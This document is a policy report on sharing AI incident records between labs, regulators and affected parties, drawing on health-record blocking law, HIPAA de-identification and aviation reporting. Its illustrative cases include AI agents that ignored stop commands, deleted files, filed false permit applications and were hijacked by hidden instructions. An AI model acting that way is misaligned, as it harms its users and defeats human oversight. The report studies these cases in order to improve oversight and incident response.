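Congress had already acted by the time these surveys appeared. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* explains that, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a practice is information blocking if it is likely to obstruct or seriously discourage people who want to obtain, send or use electronic health records. The definition excludes practices that another law requires or that meet a published exception. Some exceptions protect privacy or security, and a holder must meet an exception's conditions to rely on it.

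The act covers three kinds of organisation and applies different knowledge tests and penalties to them. McDermott's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement "crackdown"* sets out the tests, and Reynolds's *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (2026) describes the consequences for doctors.

| Who | What the government has to show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
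| Developers of certified record software | They knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to interfere | Up to $1 million per violation; possible loss of certification |
| Exchanges and networks | The same | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Health care providers | They knew that the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere | Lower Medicare pay; for doctors, name and conduct posted publicly |

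The stricter "should have known" test for developers leaves less room for deliberate ignorance. The maximum fine is for particularly egregious conduct, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS-OIG Releases Final Rule Implementing Information Blocking Penalties*, so the usual fine should be lower.

Enforcement took years to begin. The rules began to apply in April 2021, and the health department's inspector general issued the rule on fines in July 2023. In September 2025 the health secretary directed resources to enforcement. Yet Mondaq's *The Wait Is Over*, a law firm's alert from February 2026, reports no enforcement since 2021, despite nearly 1,600 complaints. That month ONC, the federal health IT office, announced that it had begun sending software developers letters of nonconformity. The Sequoia Project, which works on health record exchange, notes that these letters are not penalties but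 can lead to loss of certification or referral for fines.

Reynolds reports that the number of possible claims had reached 2,450 by October 2026. That month, the department finalised a rule that eases software certification but put off its proposed changes to information blocking (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). The EHR Association (2026), the software makers' trade body, welcomed the delay.

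The parties accused in the complaints differ from those blamed in the surveys. In ONC's first data release, *Information Blocking Claims*, 208 of 274 claims (76%) came from patients or people acting for them, and 211 (77%) were against providers. Only 46 seemed to be against software developers. Patients deal with a clinic's front desk and seldom see the contract behind its software. A complaints system finds the kinds of blocking that complainants can see. This is a serious problem for AI, because the people affected by an incident may never hear of it.

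### Whether behaviour changed

Surveys suggest that blocking became less common after the rules took effect, even without fines.

| Who answered | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that perceived possible blocking by anyone | 42% in 2021 | 19% |
| Exchange organisations that experienced possible blocking | Over 90% in 2019 | 71% |

The hospital figures come from EHR Intelligence's *ONC*, which covers a survey of 2,092 hospitals, and from ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking*. Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026) gives the figures for exchanges and adds that some organisations may still block information frequently.

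The decline is probably real, because two groups with different interests both report it. The rise in complaints does not refute it, because people have to learn that a complaints portal exists before they can use it. The cause of the decline is much less certain. Federal rules also required software with a standard interface, networks connected to each other, and hospitals became more used to exchange. There was no comparison group like the ineligible hospitals in the HITECH study.

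The law may have worked partly by changing the default. A hospital lawyer who once advised refusing a request when in doubt now has to find an exception that justifies the refusal. This would affect organisations that want to obey the law far more than those that block on purpose. Leavitt Partners' *The Block Stops Here!* (2025), a consultancy's proposal for tougher rules, calls blocking "largely unchecked" and blames a lack of enforcement resources and ambiguities in the statute.

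### A laboratory's choice in numbers

In Miller and Tucker's model, a hospital shares if the value of better care, minus any added cost, plus any change in revenue, comes to zero or more. A laboratory deciding whether to share one incident record has a few more things to weigh. If it cares only about money, it will share when

*I* + *G* + *p*(*F* + *C*) > *L* + *R* + *A* + *T*

The left side is what the company gains by sharing, including the penalties it avoids, and the right side is what it loses. The values below are invented and describe an embarrassing event that caused no serious harm.

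| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Added liability: a 3% chance that the report adds $20 million to a court award | $600,000 |
| *R* | Bad publicity | $250,000 |
| *A* | Advantage lost through what rivals learn | $100,000 |
| *T* | Staff time | $50,000 |
| *I* | Value of the records that other members send in return | $200,000 |
| *G* | Goodwill from regulators and customers | $100,000 |
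| *F* | Fine for withholding | $1 million |
| *C* | Further damage if the public learns that the company hid the event | $4 million |
| *p* | Chance that the withholding comes to light and brings both | 2% |

Sharing costs $1 million in total. It brings in $300,000 and avoids an expected penalty of $100,000 (a 2% chance of a $5 million penalty), so the company is $600,000 better off if it doesn't share. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

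| Change | Cost of sharing | Gain from sharing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | Withhold |
| Fine rises to $10 million | $1,000,000 | $580,000 | Withhold |
| Detection rises to 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 | Share |
| Legal protection removes 80% of the liability | $520,000 | $400,000 | Withhold |
| The same protection, and detection rises to 5% | $520,000 | $550,000 | Share |
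| The same protection, and members send twice as much in return | $520,000 | $600,000 | Share |

Raising the $1 million fine tenfold adds only $180,000 to the expected penalty, because the company expects to pay it one time in 50. Raising the chance of detection tenfold, from 2% to 20%, adds $900,000, because it increases the expected damage from exposure as well as the expected fine. For the company to share, the fine would have to reach $31 million or the chance of detection 14%, with the other unchanged.

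The Cures Act and California's SB 53 both cap fines at $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act allows much larger fines for the most powerful general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a 2% chance of the maximum would mean an expected fine of $6 million, easily enough to change its decision about withholding a report. But a company probably wouldn't expect the maximum for one missing report. Very large fines can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to search its own test transcripts so widely if every discovery had risked a ruinous fine.

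The model fits some records better than others. After a death or a large outage, outsiders will usually find out, so *p* is already high and a company gains little by hiding the event. Sharing a minor near miss does the company little harm if the record shows no victim and no obvious fault. Companies have the most reason to withhold records between these extremes, where the event would be embarrassing and isn't visible from outside. Detecting these events depends mostly on employees, outside evaluators and the victim's own logs.

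### What laboratories have done so far

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025 is the best example of labs choosing to share information even though they face no fine for withholding it. Members receive information in return and may use it for only nine purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and responding to incidents. A rival therefore can't legally use a shared flaw to improve its sales pitch. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms, but it hasn't published the number of records shared or any examples that outsiders could check.

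The agreement mainly covers problems that all six members have in common. A company risks little embarrassment by warning its rivals about a new jailbreak, but more by telling them that its own staff ignored an alarm. The agreement's success with records of common problems is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would share records of their own mistakes.

The Australian Medicare breach was closer to the second kind. It happened in June 2026, and OpenAI told the government in September, a month after discovering it. The model explains part of that delay, since the portal's operators had no useful records to send back and disclosure was certain to attract bad publicity. But the email to a general inbox and the wait for a finished investigation look more like poor preparation than concealment. A named contact and a form that accepts preliminary facts would have addressed both problems,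 and the threat of a fine for late notice might have given somebody a reason to set them up beforehand.

Anthropic's decision to tell the Philadelphia police about its false tip does not fit the model. The tip never reached investigators, so the department would probably never have traced it to the company. Narrow self-interest favoured silence. Anthropic may put a high value on a reputation for candour, or its staff may simply have thought that the police ought to know. An exchange should be careful not to replace motives like these with a fee schedule, but it can't rely on them when disclosure would do a company much more harm.

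### Protecting what a laboratory reports

The simplest way to make sharing less risky for labs is to keep their reports confidential. California exempts incident reports filed under SB 53 from its public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain one through a records request. This limits bad publicity, but it does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

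Limits on use in court go further, and American law has two useful models. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis but can still get the medical record. In aviation, parties to a crash lawsuit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusion about the probable cause, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Both laws protect opinions about what went wrong while leaving the underlying evidence available.

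A safe harbour protects labs that report incidents from the regulator's own penalties. GovAI recommends trials of such arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Under a long-running aviation scheme, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another recent violation. An AI version could require labs to report an incident within a few days of discovering it, preserve the logs and plan how to prevent a repeat.

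The main objection is that protection can shield negligence. A company that had ignored several warnings could describe them frankly in the exchange and then tell a court that it could not use the account. This is a good reason to protect only the analysis written for the exchange. Logs, emails and alerts that the company would have created anyway should stay open to courts and investigators. The safe harbour should also exclude companies that knew about a danger and carried on, and those that reported late. Under these rules, OpenAI would have got no protection for the Medicare breach, because it took a month to report it and the limit would be a few days.

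Under this compromise, legal protection may remove much less than 80% of the liability if plaintiffs can still obtain the logs. If it removed 40%, sharing would cost the company $760,000 in the model, and the company would share only if the detection rate were at least about 9%. Legal protection therefore works better alongside detection than in place of it. A successful pilot should produce reports of events that nobody outside the company knew about. If companies only report what the press has already covered, the government should end the protection.

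Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is a separate concern. Rivals that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, customers or release dates, and six companies that hold much of the market will attract attention. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit exemption. That exemption might cover sharing information about a jailbreak used in an attack, but it fits poorly with a report that a company's own agent filed false forms. Congress also gave the act an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, which gives companies little confidence in the exemption when deciding whether to build a permanent channel.

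An AI exemption could name the two kinds of record and exclude commercial information. It should also require sharing groups to admit members on fair terms. Otherwise the largest laboratories could share warnings only among themselves, leaving smaller competitors exposed to attacks that members already know how to stop. The Forum says it is working to include other frontier companies. An agreement among laboratories to delay a product would need separate legal advice, because it restricts competition much more directly than exchanging records does.

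### Raising the cost of silence

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does, as a team at OpenAI did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover contractors or staff in other roles, who may see just as much. The Cures Act protects anyone who complains by barring disclosure of information that could identify the source, and an AI exchange should do the same. An employee in a team of five may still be easy to identify from the facts alone, so whistleblowers are useful as a backstop but not as a routine source of records.

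Government buyers can ask for records in their contracts without waiting for a new law. American defence contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. A contract for an AI system could require incident reports in the exchange's format, full settings for every evaluation the seller cites, and logs kept for a fixed period. Contract terms only affect companies that want the government's business, and small suppliers may struggle with the paperwork. Companies could also comply without sharing anything useful, as with HITECH's test using a fictional patient. A buyer should ask for evidence that another organisation has opened and used the seller's records.

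A reciprocity rule would make a lab's access to shared records depend on contributing its own. This would stop a lab from collecting other labs' failure records while keeping its own private, as some healthcare provider groups do with patient records. Anthropic and OpenAI practised a simple form of reciprocity in 2025 when they tested each other's models. Miller and Tucker found that a hospital was more likely to exchange data outside its system if more of its neighbours did, although local conditions may explain part of this.

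Members should be able to earn access to the detailed library by contributing evaluation records, details of a fix, or an account of a search that found nothing, as well as incident reports. If they had to trade one incident for another, a careful laboratory might have few to offer, and a careless one could earn access by failing often. Victims, universities and small deployers may have nothing to trade, so urgent warnings should go to everyone at risk, and only access to the library should depend on contributions. This weakens the incentive to share somewhat, since those who contribute nothing still get the warnings, but a hospital should not be left exposed because its software supplier filed too few reports.

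### Whether an information-blocking rule would fit AI

The Cures Act prohibits interference with the sharing of health records, which people already had good reason to expect. Patients have a recognised claim to their records, and doctors need them to treat patients. AI records have no obvious equivalent, so if a law simply banned "AI information blocking", every dispute would depend on whether the person asking had any right to the record. The law would first have to list who has that right.

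| Claimant | What they could claim | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person or organisation that an incident affected | What the system did to them, when, which system it was, and what the developer has fixed | Their own case |
| Authority with legal responsibility for the event | The full incident record and the preserved logs | Its legal powers |
| Deployer | Known weaknesses and model changes that affect its product | No details of other customers |
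| Outside evaluator | Settings and logs behind results that the developer has published | No unpublished test questions |
| Rival developer | Warnings about a weakness that its own models may share | Anything further only through a reciprocal agreement |

The affected party has the strongest claim to see the records. The city in the first section's permit example can't clear false applications it doesn't know about. The evaluator also has a good claim, because a developer that chooses to advertise a safety score should be able to show how it got it. A rival has the weakest claim, because a general right to competitors' incident records would let labs see each other's discoveries immediately, which would reduce the reward for careful internal testing.

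The rule could borrow the Cures Act's two standards of knowledge. Developers and exchange operators would be liable for practices they should have known would interfere with sharing. A small business that deploys someone else's model would be liable only if it knew its refusal was unreasonable. As in health care, regulators would watch for excessive fees, needless delays and restrictive contracts, such as terms of service that forbid an evaluator to publish unfavourable results.

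Exceptions would cover personal data, trade secrets, details that could help an attacker, unfinished repairs, criminal investigations, court orders, and records that the holder never had or has lawfully deleted. Each exception should have conditions. For example, a developer that has not yet fixed a flaw could withhold the technical details, but would still have to tell those affected that the flaw exists and give a date for releasing the rest. Without an end date, "we are still investigating" would excuse almost any delay, including the one in the Medicare case.

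Enforcement can't rely mainly on complaints, as it does in health care, because most people on the list can't complain about a record they don't know exists. Developers would first need a duty to notify the people and organisations their systems affect. An index listing each incident by number and date, without sensitive details, would let the other claimants see what to ask for. The regulator could audit a random sample of developers' internal logs against that index, which would raise the chance of detecting withheld records without depending on whistleblowers.

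Unlike doctors, who have to record a patient's treatment to continue it, labs can often carry on without recording an incident. A rule that penalized only the withholding of existing records would therefore reward the labs that recorded the least. The rule would also have to require labs to create a basic record of each covered event and keep the logs behind it, and the penalty for failing to do so should be at least as high as the penalty for refusing to share.

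## Protecting personal data, trade secrets and dangerous details

An incident log may contain enough detail for someone to cause another incident. A shopping agent's log, for example, might include a customer's address, the password to a store account and the hidden instructions that an attacker used to hijack the agent. An investigator may need all three, but a rival laboratory probably needs only the attacker's instructions, and the public needs none of them.

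### What can make a record unsafe to share

| Content | Harm if it spreads | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Exposes private matters that users never meant others to read | Share only the lines that bear on the event |
| Third parties' data | Exposes people or organisations that never used the system | Remove the details, and tell those affected what will circulate |
| Reporter's identity | Retaliation, and fewer reports in future | Store it apart from the record, visible only to intake staff |
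| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how a model works | Give them only to investigators |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Attackers exploit them before the fix | Delay the details until a set date |
| Hazardous biological or cyber content | Any reader can reuse it | Describe the danger and keep the method with a few specialists |
| Test questions | Later models train on them, so scores stop measuring ability | Publish samples and keep the rest secret |

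These controls need to last for different lengths of time. Details of a software flaw usually become much less dangerous once it is fixed, and security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous has no similar date for release. Developers may be unable to fix a jailbreak completely, so the delay in sharing its details should end on a set date even if the repair is unfinished, unless a reviewer extends it.

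For hazardous content, the shared record can state what kind of help the model gave, how far that help went beyond public sources and which safeguard failed. Other labs can often test a jailbreak in a harmless form by keeping its wording but replacing the request for a weapon with a request for an insult. Some jailbreaks work only on certain subjects, so a model that passes the harmless version may still be vulnerable to the original.

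Test questions are hard to protect because running them on a developer's service reveals them to the developer. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store no inputs or outputs by default. An evaluator could use such an agreement to protect a secret test, but the developer would then have no log if the test caused an incident, so the evaluator should keep its own.

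### How the health privacy rules work

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 law that called for patient numbers, also led to federal privacy rules for health records. According to HHS, the federal health department, hospitals generally need a patient's authorization to use or disclose identifiable information. The main exceptions are treatment, payment and health care operations, such as quality checks and audits. Hospitals may ask for consent for these purposes but don't have to.

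The exceptions are narrower for purposes further from the patient's care. A hospital can send a record to any provider treating the patient. It can send a record for another organisation's quality checks only if both organisations have or had a relationship with the patient and the record concerns that relationship.

A hospital must also take reasonable steps to disclose only what the purpose requires, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. It can write one protocol for routine requests but must review unusual ones individually. The rule has six exemptions: treatment, disclosure to the patient, uses the patient has authorized, compliance with HIPAA's administrative rules, enforcement by HHS, and disclosures that another law requires. If a public agency states that it is asking for the minimum it needs, the hospital may rely on that statement when doing so is reasonable.

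An AI exchange could copy most of this. Members would agree in advance which fields each purpose requires, so that they would not have to negotiate over routine requests. Emergency responders would be exempt from the minimum, as treating doctors are. Hospitals can also decide for themselves what an agency needs. Giving AI developers the same right would be riskier, because the developer may be the subject of the inquiry.

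Addiction-treatment records have stricter rules, because fear of discrimination or prosecution can keep people from seeking treatment. The law firm Mintz (2026) explains that treatment programmes used to need a separate consent for each disclosure. Under a 2024 rule, which organisations had to follow by 16 February 2026, one consent can cover all future disclosures for treatment, payment and operations. HHS says the records still can't be used as evidence against the patient without written consent or a court order.

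The new rule loosened the limits on who could receive a record but still restricted how recipients could use it. An AI exchange could similarly let members share an employee's report but prohibit them from using it to discipline the employee.

### Whether privacy rules slowed exchange

Privacy rules seem to have slowed health record exchange, though probably less than practical problems did. *Successes and Barriers of Health Information Exchange Participation Across Hospitals* reports on 40 South Carolina hospitals in 2020. Thirteen (33%) named privacy laws as a barrier, and 27 (68%) had trouble finding contact details for the providers they wanted to send records to.

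Differences between states' rules caused some of the difficulty. *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange* (Mello, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2018) concludes that legal barriers had eased over the previous decade but that varying consent requirements remained a challenge. *Opt-In Consent Policies* (2020) finds that hospitals in states requiring explicit consent reported more regulatory barriers in 2016, especially hospitals with less advanced technology. This is only a correlation, and those states may differ in other ways.

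The problem also arises in Australia, where a data custodian in *Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research* had to consider three laws, and possibly a fourth, before deciding whether to release data.

Cautious readings of the law add to the delay. In Canada, *A qualitative analysis of information sharing for children with medical complexity* found that a provincial privacy law left organisations to interpret words such as "necessary" for themselves. Privacy officers wrote differing policies and read the law more cautiously than frontline staff did, especially on email. HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* responds to the fear that these restrictions would keep records from doctors treating a patient, though those doctors are exempt from them.

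However, consent requirements don't always reduce data sharing. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* examines state laws that encouraged health information exchanges, regulated privacy or did both. Among states with such laws, only those that combined incentives with consent requirements saw a net increase in working exchanges, according to a summary from the Mendoza College of Business. Perhaps clear rules reassured patients and helped hospitals understand what they could do. An AI exchange should therefore aim for one clear rule with worked examples, which may matter more than leniency.

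### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification means removing details or making them less precise so that a record no longer identifies a person or organisation. Once a hospital has de-identified a health record, HIPAA's privacy limits no longer apply to it. HHS describes two ways to de-identify records.

One way for a hospital to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, internet addresses, account numbers and full-face photographs. It must also remove everything but the year from dates, and any place smaller than a state, although it can keep the first three digits of a postcode if they cover more than 20,000 people. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. A record describing a former president of the state university would fail that last condition, even without the name.

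Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine and document that the expected recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone. HHS sets no numerical limit for that chance. The expert can keep useful details such as exact dates, but the finding applies to a particular recipient and may need to be renewed as other data becomes available. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk.

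Slightly more detail can make people much easier to identify. HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit postcode is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. Using the full birth date and five-digit postcode instead raises the figure to over 50%.

A fixed list of identifiers works less well for AI incidents because the details that reveal a company vary from case to case. The ten invented records below contain no company names.

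| No. | Product | Country | Week of 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companion app | Ireland | 4 | Gave harmful advice |
| 2 | Tutoring app | Canada | 11 | Exposed a user's data |
| 3 | Shopping agent | Japan | 19 | Made an unauthorised purchase |
| 4 | Coding agent | Germany | 6 | Deleted files |
| 5 | Coding agent | United States | 15 | Deleted files |
| 6 | Hiring assistant | France | 22 | Exposed an applicant's data |
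| 7 | Benefits agent | Estonia | 28 | Ignored a stop command |
| 8 | Coding agent | United States | 28 | Ignored a stop command |
| 9 | Insurance agent | Japan | 29 | Ignored a stop command |
| 10 | Coding agent | Germany | 41 | Deleted files |

Each combination of product, country and week is unique, but an outsider also needs a source that names companies to identify the one behind a record. Suppose public contracts show that two companies supply benefits agents in Estonia, and a newspaper reported that one of them suspended its service in the week of 6 July, which is week 28. An outsider could then link record 7 to that company.

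A common defence is *k*-anonymity, which requires each record to share its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. To reach *k* = 3 here, an analyst might first replace products with "consumer" or "workplace", countries with continents and weeks with quarters. All ten records would still be unique. The analyst would have to drop location altogether and use half-years:

| Released group | Records | What went wrong |
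|---|---|---|
| Consumer, January to June | 3 | One case each of harmful advice, exposed data and an unauthorised purchase |
| Workplace, January to June | 3 | Two file deletions, one case of exposed data |
| Workplace, July to December | 4 | Three ignored stop commands, one file deletion |

The released table hides the most important pattern in the original data. Three different products in three countries ignored stop commands within two weeks, which suggests a shared cause, such as a model update. The released version shows only three such incidents in six months. Readers also cannot compare countries or see that every file deletion involved a coding agent.

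The groups also protect companies less than their size suggests. Anyone who knows that a company reported a workplace incident in the second half of the year can infer a 75% chance that its product ignored a stop command. If all four records involved one developer's model, the group would not hide that developer at all. An exchange should therefore count companies as well as records when it sets a minimum group size. Because there are so few large developers, groups that hid them reliably would often be too broad to be useful. The exchange should protect developers' records mainly by limiting access, and should not promise developers anonymity among their peers.

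### Categories, narratives and the aviation model

Free text is especially hard to de-identify because identifying details can appear anywhere in it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) proposes that standard reports on compromised AI agents avoid narrative text. Reporters would instead choose from categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. The proposal draws on contributions from 23 experts but has not been trialled.

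Replacing free text with categories conflicts with what investigators need, since a category such as "tool failure" doesn't show how one step led to the next. Sidhu and colleagues list balancing the two as an open problem in the field. The best compromise is probably to publish the categories and keep the narrative for readers with more access. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with different levels of detail for public release, reproducing an incident and use in court.

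They also warn that publishing only totals can leak information. Suppose an exchange publishes the total for a category once it has three reports. A company that suspects a rival of having an incident could file two false reports in that category. If a total of three then appears, the company knows that somebody else has filed exactly one report. Checking reporters' identities and requiring reports from three separate companies would make this much harder. The exchange could also add random noise to its totals, but in a category with three or four incidents, enough noise to hide one incident would also hide most of the information in the total.

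An attacker could also break into a system whose owner must report incidents, hoping the report will reveal the owner's secrets. This is another reason to leave most of the evidence out of the report itself.

European aviation shows that a reporting duty can coexist with protection for the people who report. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU Regulation 376/2014, which provides for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other listed staff have 72 hours to report specified events. The regulation also requires de-identification, and authorities keep personal details out of the national databases. Under its "just culture" principle, employers don't punish staff for honest mistakes, though gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable.

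AI regulators could copy the protection for individuals almost unchanged. An engineer's name adds little to an incident record, and the regulator would still know which company to contact. Hiding the company's identity would be harder than in aviation, where dozens of airlines may fly the same type of aircraft.

### Tiers of access

An exchange can give different readers different versions of a record. It can label each version with the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams already use to show how widely information may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol.

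CLEAR information can go anywhere, while GREEN information can circulate within a community but not on public channels. AMBER limits it to people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. This is how the labels could apply to the first section's invented case, in which a test agent filed three false permit applications:

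| Tier | Who has access | What it contains | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | An agent under test filed false forms with a public body | CLEAR |
| Member library | All members of the exchange | The missing practice form, the agent's tools and the fix | GREEN |
| Restricted record | Staff who need it at the regulator and other named organisations | The city, the dates, the model snapshot and the agent's instructions | AMBER+STRICT |
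| Sealed evidence | Named investigators | Full logs, including any passwords or personal data | RED |

Members should label each field separately, because otherwise a single password in a record would keep everyone else from seeing the fix. They also need a separate label for permitted uses, because the protocol controls who may pass information on but not whether a regulator may use a record to impose a fine. The protocol doesn't override a court order or a public records law.

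Access tiers can also keep the public from learning what investigators found. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing parts of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends. An exchange could require a public summary of every closed case and set a review date for each restricted field.

### Controlled rooms and queries that travel

Sealed evidence may not have to leave the organisation that holds it. Investigators can read the files on a secure computer in a controlled room, where a checker reviews their notes before the notes leave the room. Statistical agencies give researchers access to confidential records this way. For AI incidents, Ezell and colleagues also propose on-site access to the model, or a special interface to it, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

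Controlled rooms are slow and admit few people, and those people will still remember what they read. If the developer runs the room, it can also see which files interest the investigators and choose which ones to load, so a neutral host would be better for an enforcement case.

Another approach is for each member to run the same program on its own records and return only the totals. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system uses this method to study the safety of medicines with data from insurers and health systems. An AI exchange could ask every developer how many of its agents had ignored a stop command in a given fortnight. This would have revealed the cluster in the ten-record example without naming a customer.

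The method works only if members code their records the same way, and it finds only what somebody thought to ask about. The person asking can't easily check that a member searched all its records. Repeated queries can also expose a single case. If one query finds 14 incidents in Europe and another finds 13 in Europe outside Estonia, Estonia had one. The exchange needs a minimum count for answers and a log of past queries so it can refuse a question that would isolate one record.

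### Personal data across borders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people, such as users' conversations and employees' names, but not a company's trade secrets or a model's temperature setting. Replacing names with codes usually doesn't exempt a company's data, because the company can reverse the codes. In 2025 the EU's highest court accepted that the same coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Exchanges should apply this ruling cautiously, because research that Sidhu and colleagues cite shows that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data treated this way.

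A company also needs a legal ground for sharing personal data. A reporting duty in EU law can provide one, but a duty in Californian law can't. A company that shares voluntarily would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the record. Health information and some other sensitive data need a further justification.

Records containing personal data must meet another condition before they leave the EU. The European Commission has approved the data protections of some countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Its approval for the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme, so a government body such as NIST can't receive data under it. Most other transfers need standard contract terms or, between public authorities, a binding agreement. Letting an analyst in Washington open a log stored in Dublin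 also counts as a transfer, so offering remote access through a controlled room doesn't avoid these rules.

The simplest solution is to remove personal data before a record leaves Europe. The eleven-field core proposed earlier needs very little of it, since the record can name an organisation as the reporter and describe the affected party as "one user". Full logs can stay in Europe until an investigation justifies a transfer.

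How long to keep logs is harder to settle, because GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. This is better than keeping all logs for a long time, because most conversations will never matter to an investigation.

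### Telling a privacy limit from a pretext

All these protections give a reluctant company something to cite. *A systematic review of barriers to data sharing in public health* describes legal barriers as partly the result of holders' underlying willingness, or unwillingness, to share. Five questions help to show whether a refusal is justified:

1. Which field is the problem, and whom would its release harm?
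2. Which rule forbids giving that field to this recipient for this purpose?
3. What can the holder release instead, such as a coarser value, a redacted extract or access in a controlled room?
4. When will the restriction end, or when will somebody review it?
5. Does the holder already give the same information to others when that suits it?

Anthropic's decision not to name the organisations affected by its October cases does well on most of these questions, because it withheld only their names, to protect them, and published the rest of the account. A review date would have strengthened the case for withholding them. A developer that cited users' privacy to withhold the temperature and harness version behind a published score would fail the first question, because neither is personal data.

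The fifth question is often the most revealing. For example, large hospital systems shared less with rival hospitals but no less with insurers. Privacy law alone would not easily explain that difference.

A refusal that fails the test may still be an honest mistake, as the Canadian privacy officers' caution suggests. The regulator should first send a written clarification, then penalize holders who continue to refuse. When the dispute is over a field the requester can't see, a neutral reviewer should inspect it, because otherwise only the holder could judge whether its reason for refusing is valid.

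## Building the channel, testing it and measuring whether it works

Organisations need a way to send records to each other, as well as rules about who may see each field. A single channel is unlikely to work well for both urgent warnings and research requests, because a warning about an escaped agent has to reach the right person within hours, while a researcher comparing test results can wait a week for an answer.

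### Three ways to move a record

In a central register, members send their records to one operator, who stores them and makes them searchable. The operator can count events and notice when several companies report similar failures. But a collection of everyone's failures is an attractive target for hackers, and members lose control of any copy they hand over.

In a federation, records stay with their holders, and members answer one another's queries. TEFCA, the national framework for exchanging US health records, works this way. *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026), from the Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA, describes how hub networks connect directly to each other and to their own participants, which can in turn connect smaller organisations. When a clinic wants a new patient's records, its software sends its hub the patient's details and an approved purpose, such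 as treatment. The hub passes the query to other hubs, which look for a match among their participants and return any documents they find.

Hubs greatly reduce the number of connections a large network needs. The Sequoia Project's *ONC Increases Funding for TEFCA RCE in New Contract Year* (2026) reports 11 hubs representing more than 23,000 organisations. Linking every pair of hubs takes 55 connections (11 × 10 ÷ 2), while linking every pair of 23,000 organisations would take about 264 million. An AI exchange with a dozen members would need at most 66 direct connections, so it has little reason to build hubs. It might still want federated queries, because they let a developer keep its logs on its own systems.

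TEFCA started slowly. ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026) reports about 10 million documents before 2025 and a total of 464 million by the end of 2025. By August 2026 the total had passed 1.5 billion. Carequality, an older framework that also connects separate networks, is still much busier. Its *Public Informational Call* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion exchanges a month in February, and its *A New Chapter of Trust* (2026) reports 1.5 billion records a month in the spring. If the two frameworks count in similar ways, TEFCA's total since December 2023 equals about one month of Carequality's traffic.

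A federation also needs a lot of supervision, because each member has to trust queries from organisations it has never dealt with. TEFCA's governing bodies and working groups held 117 meetings in 2025 and 2026. They are now discussing a public list of organisations that TEFCA has suspended or removed for breaking its rules. *All Participant Call* (2026), from eHealth Exchange, one of the hubs, mentions 11 corrective action plans. ONC's *HHS Expands Secure Access to Health Records Through the TEFCA Network* announces a new contract to verify that participants follow the required procedures.

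Organisations can also send messages directly to recipients they choose. American health care organisations do this with a form of secure email between verified addresses. DirectTrust (2026), which accredits the services, counted about 1.89 billion messages in 2025.

Cybersecurity teams share machine-readable warnings using two standards, STIX and TAXII. STIX defines the contents of a message, such as an attacker's method or an internet address to block. TAXII defines how software fetches messages from a server or adds new ones. A bank's software might check its industry group's server every few minutes and block any new address it finds. Each STIX object has a permanent identifier and the date it was last changed, and its author can revoke it, so a correction reaches everyone who received the original.

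An AI exchange could use STIX for technical clues, such as the addresses an escaped agent contacted. It would be a poor format for the whole incident record, because the designers of version 2.1 defined little more than a name and a description for its incident object.

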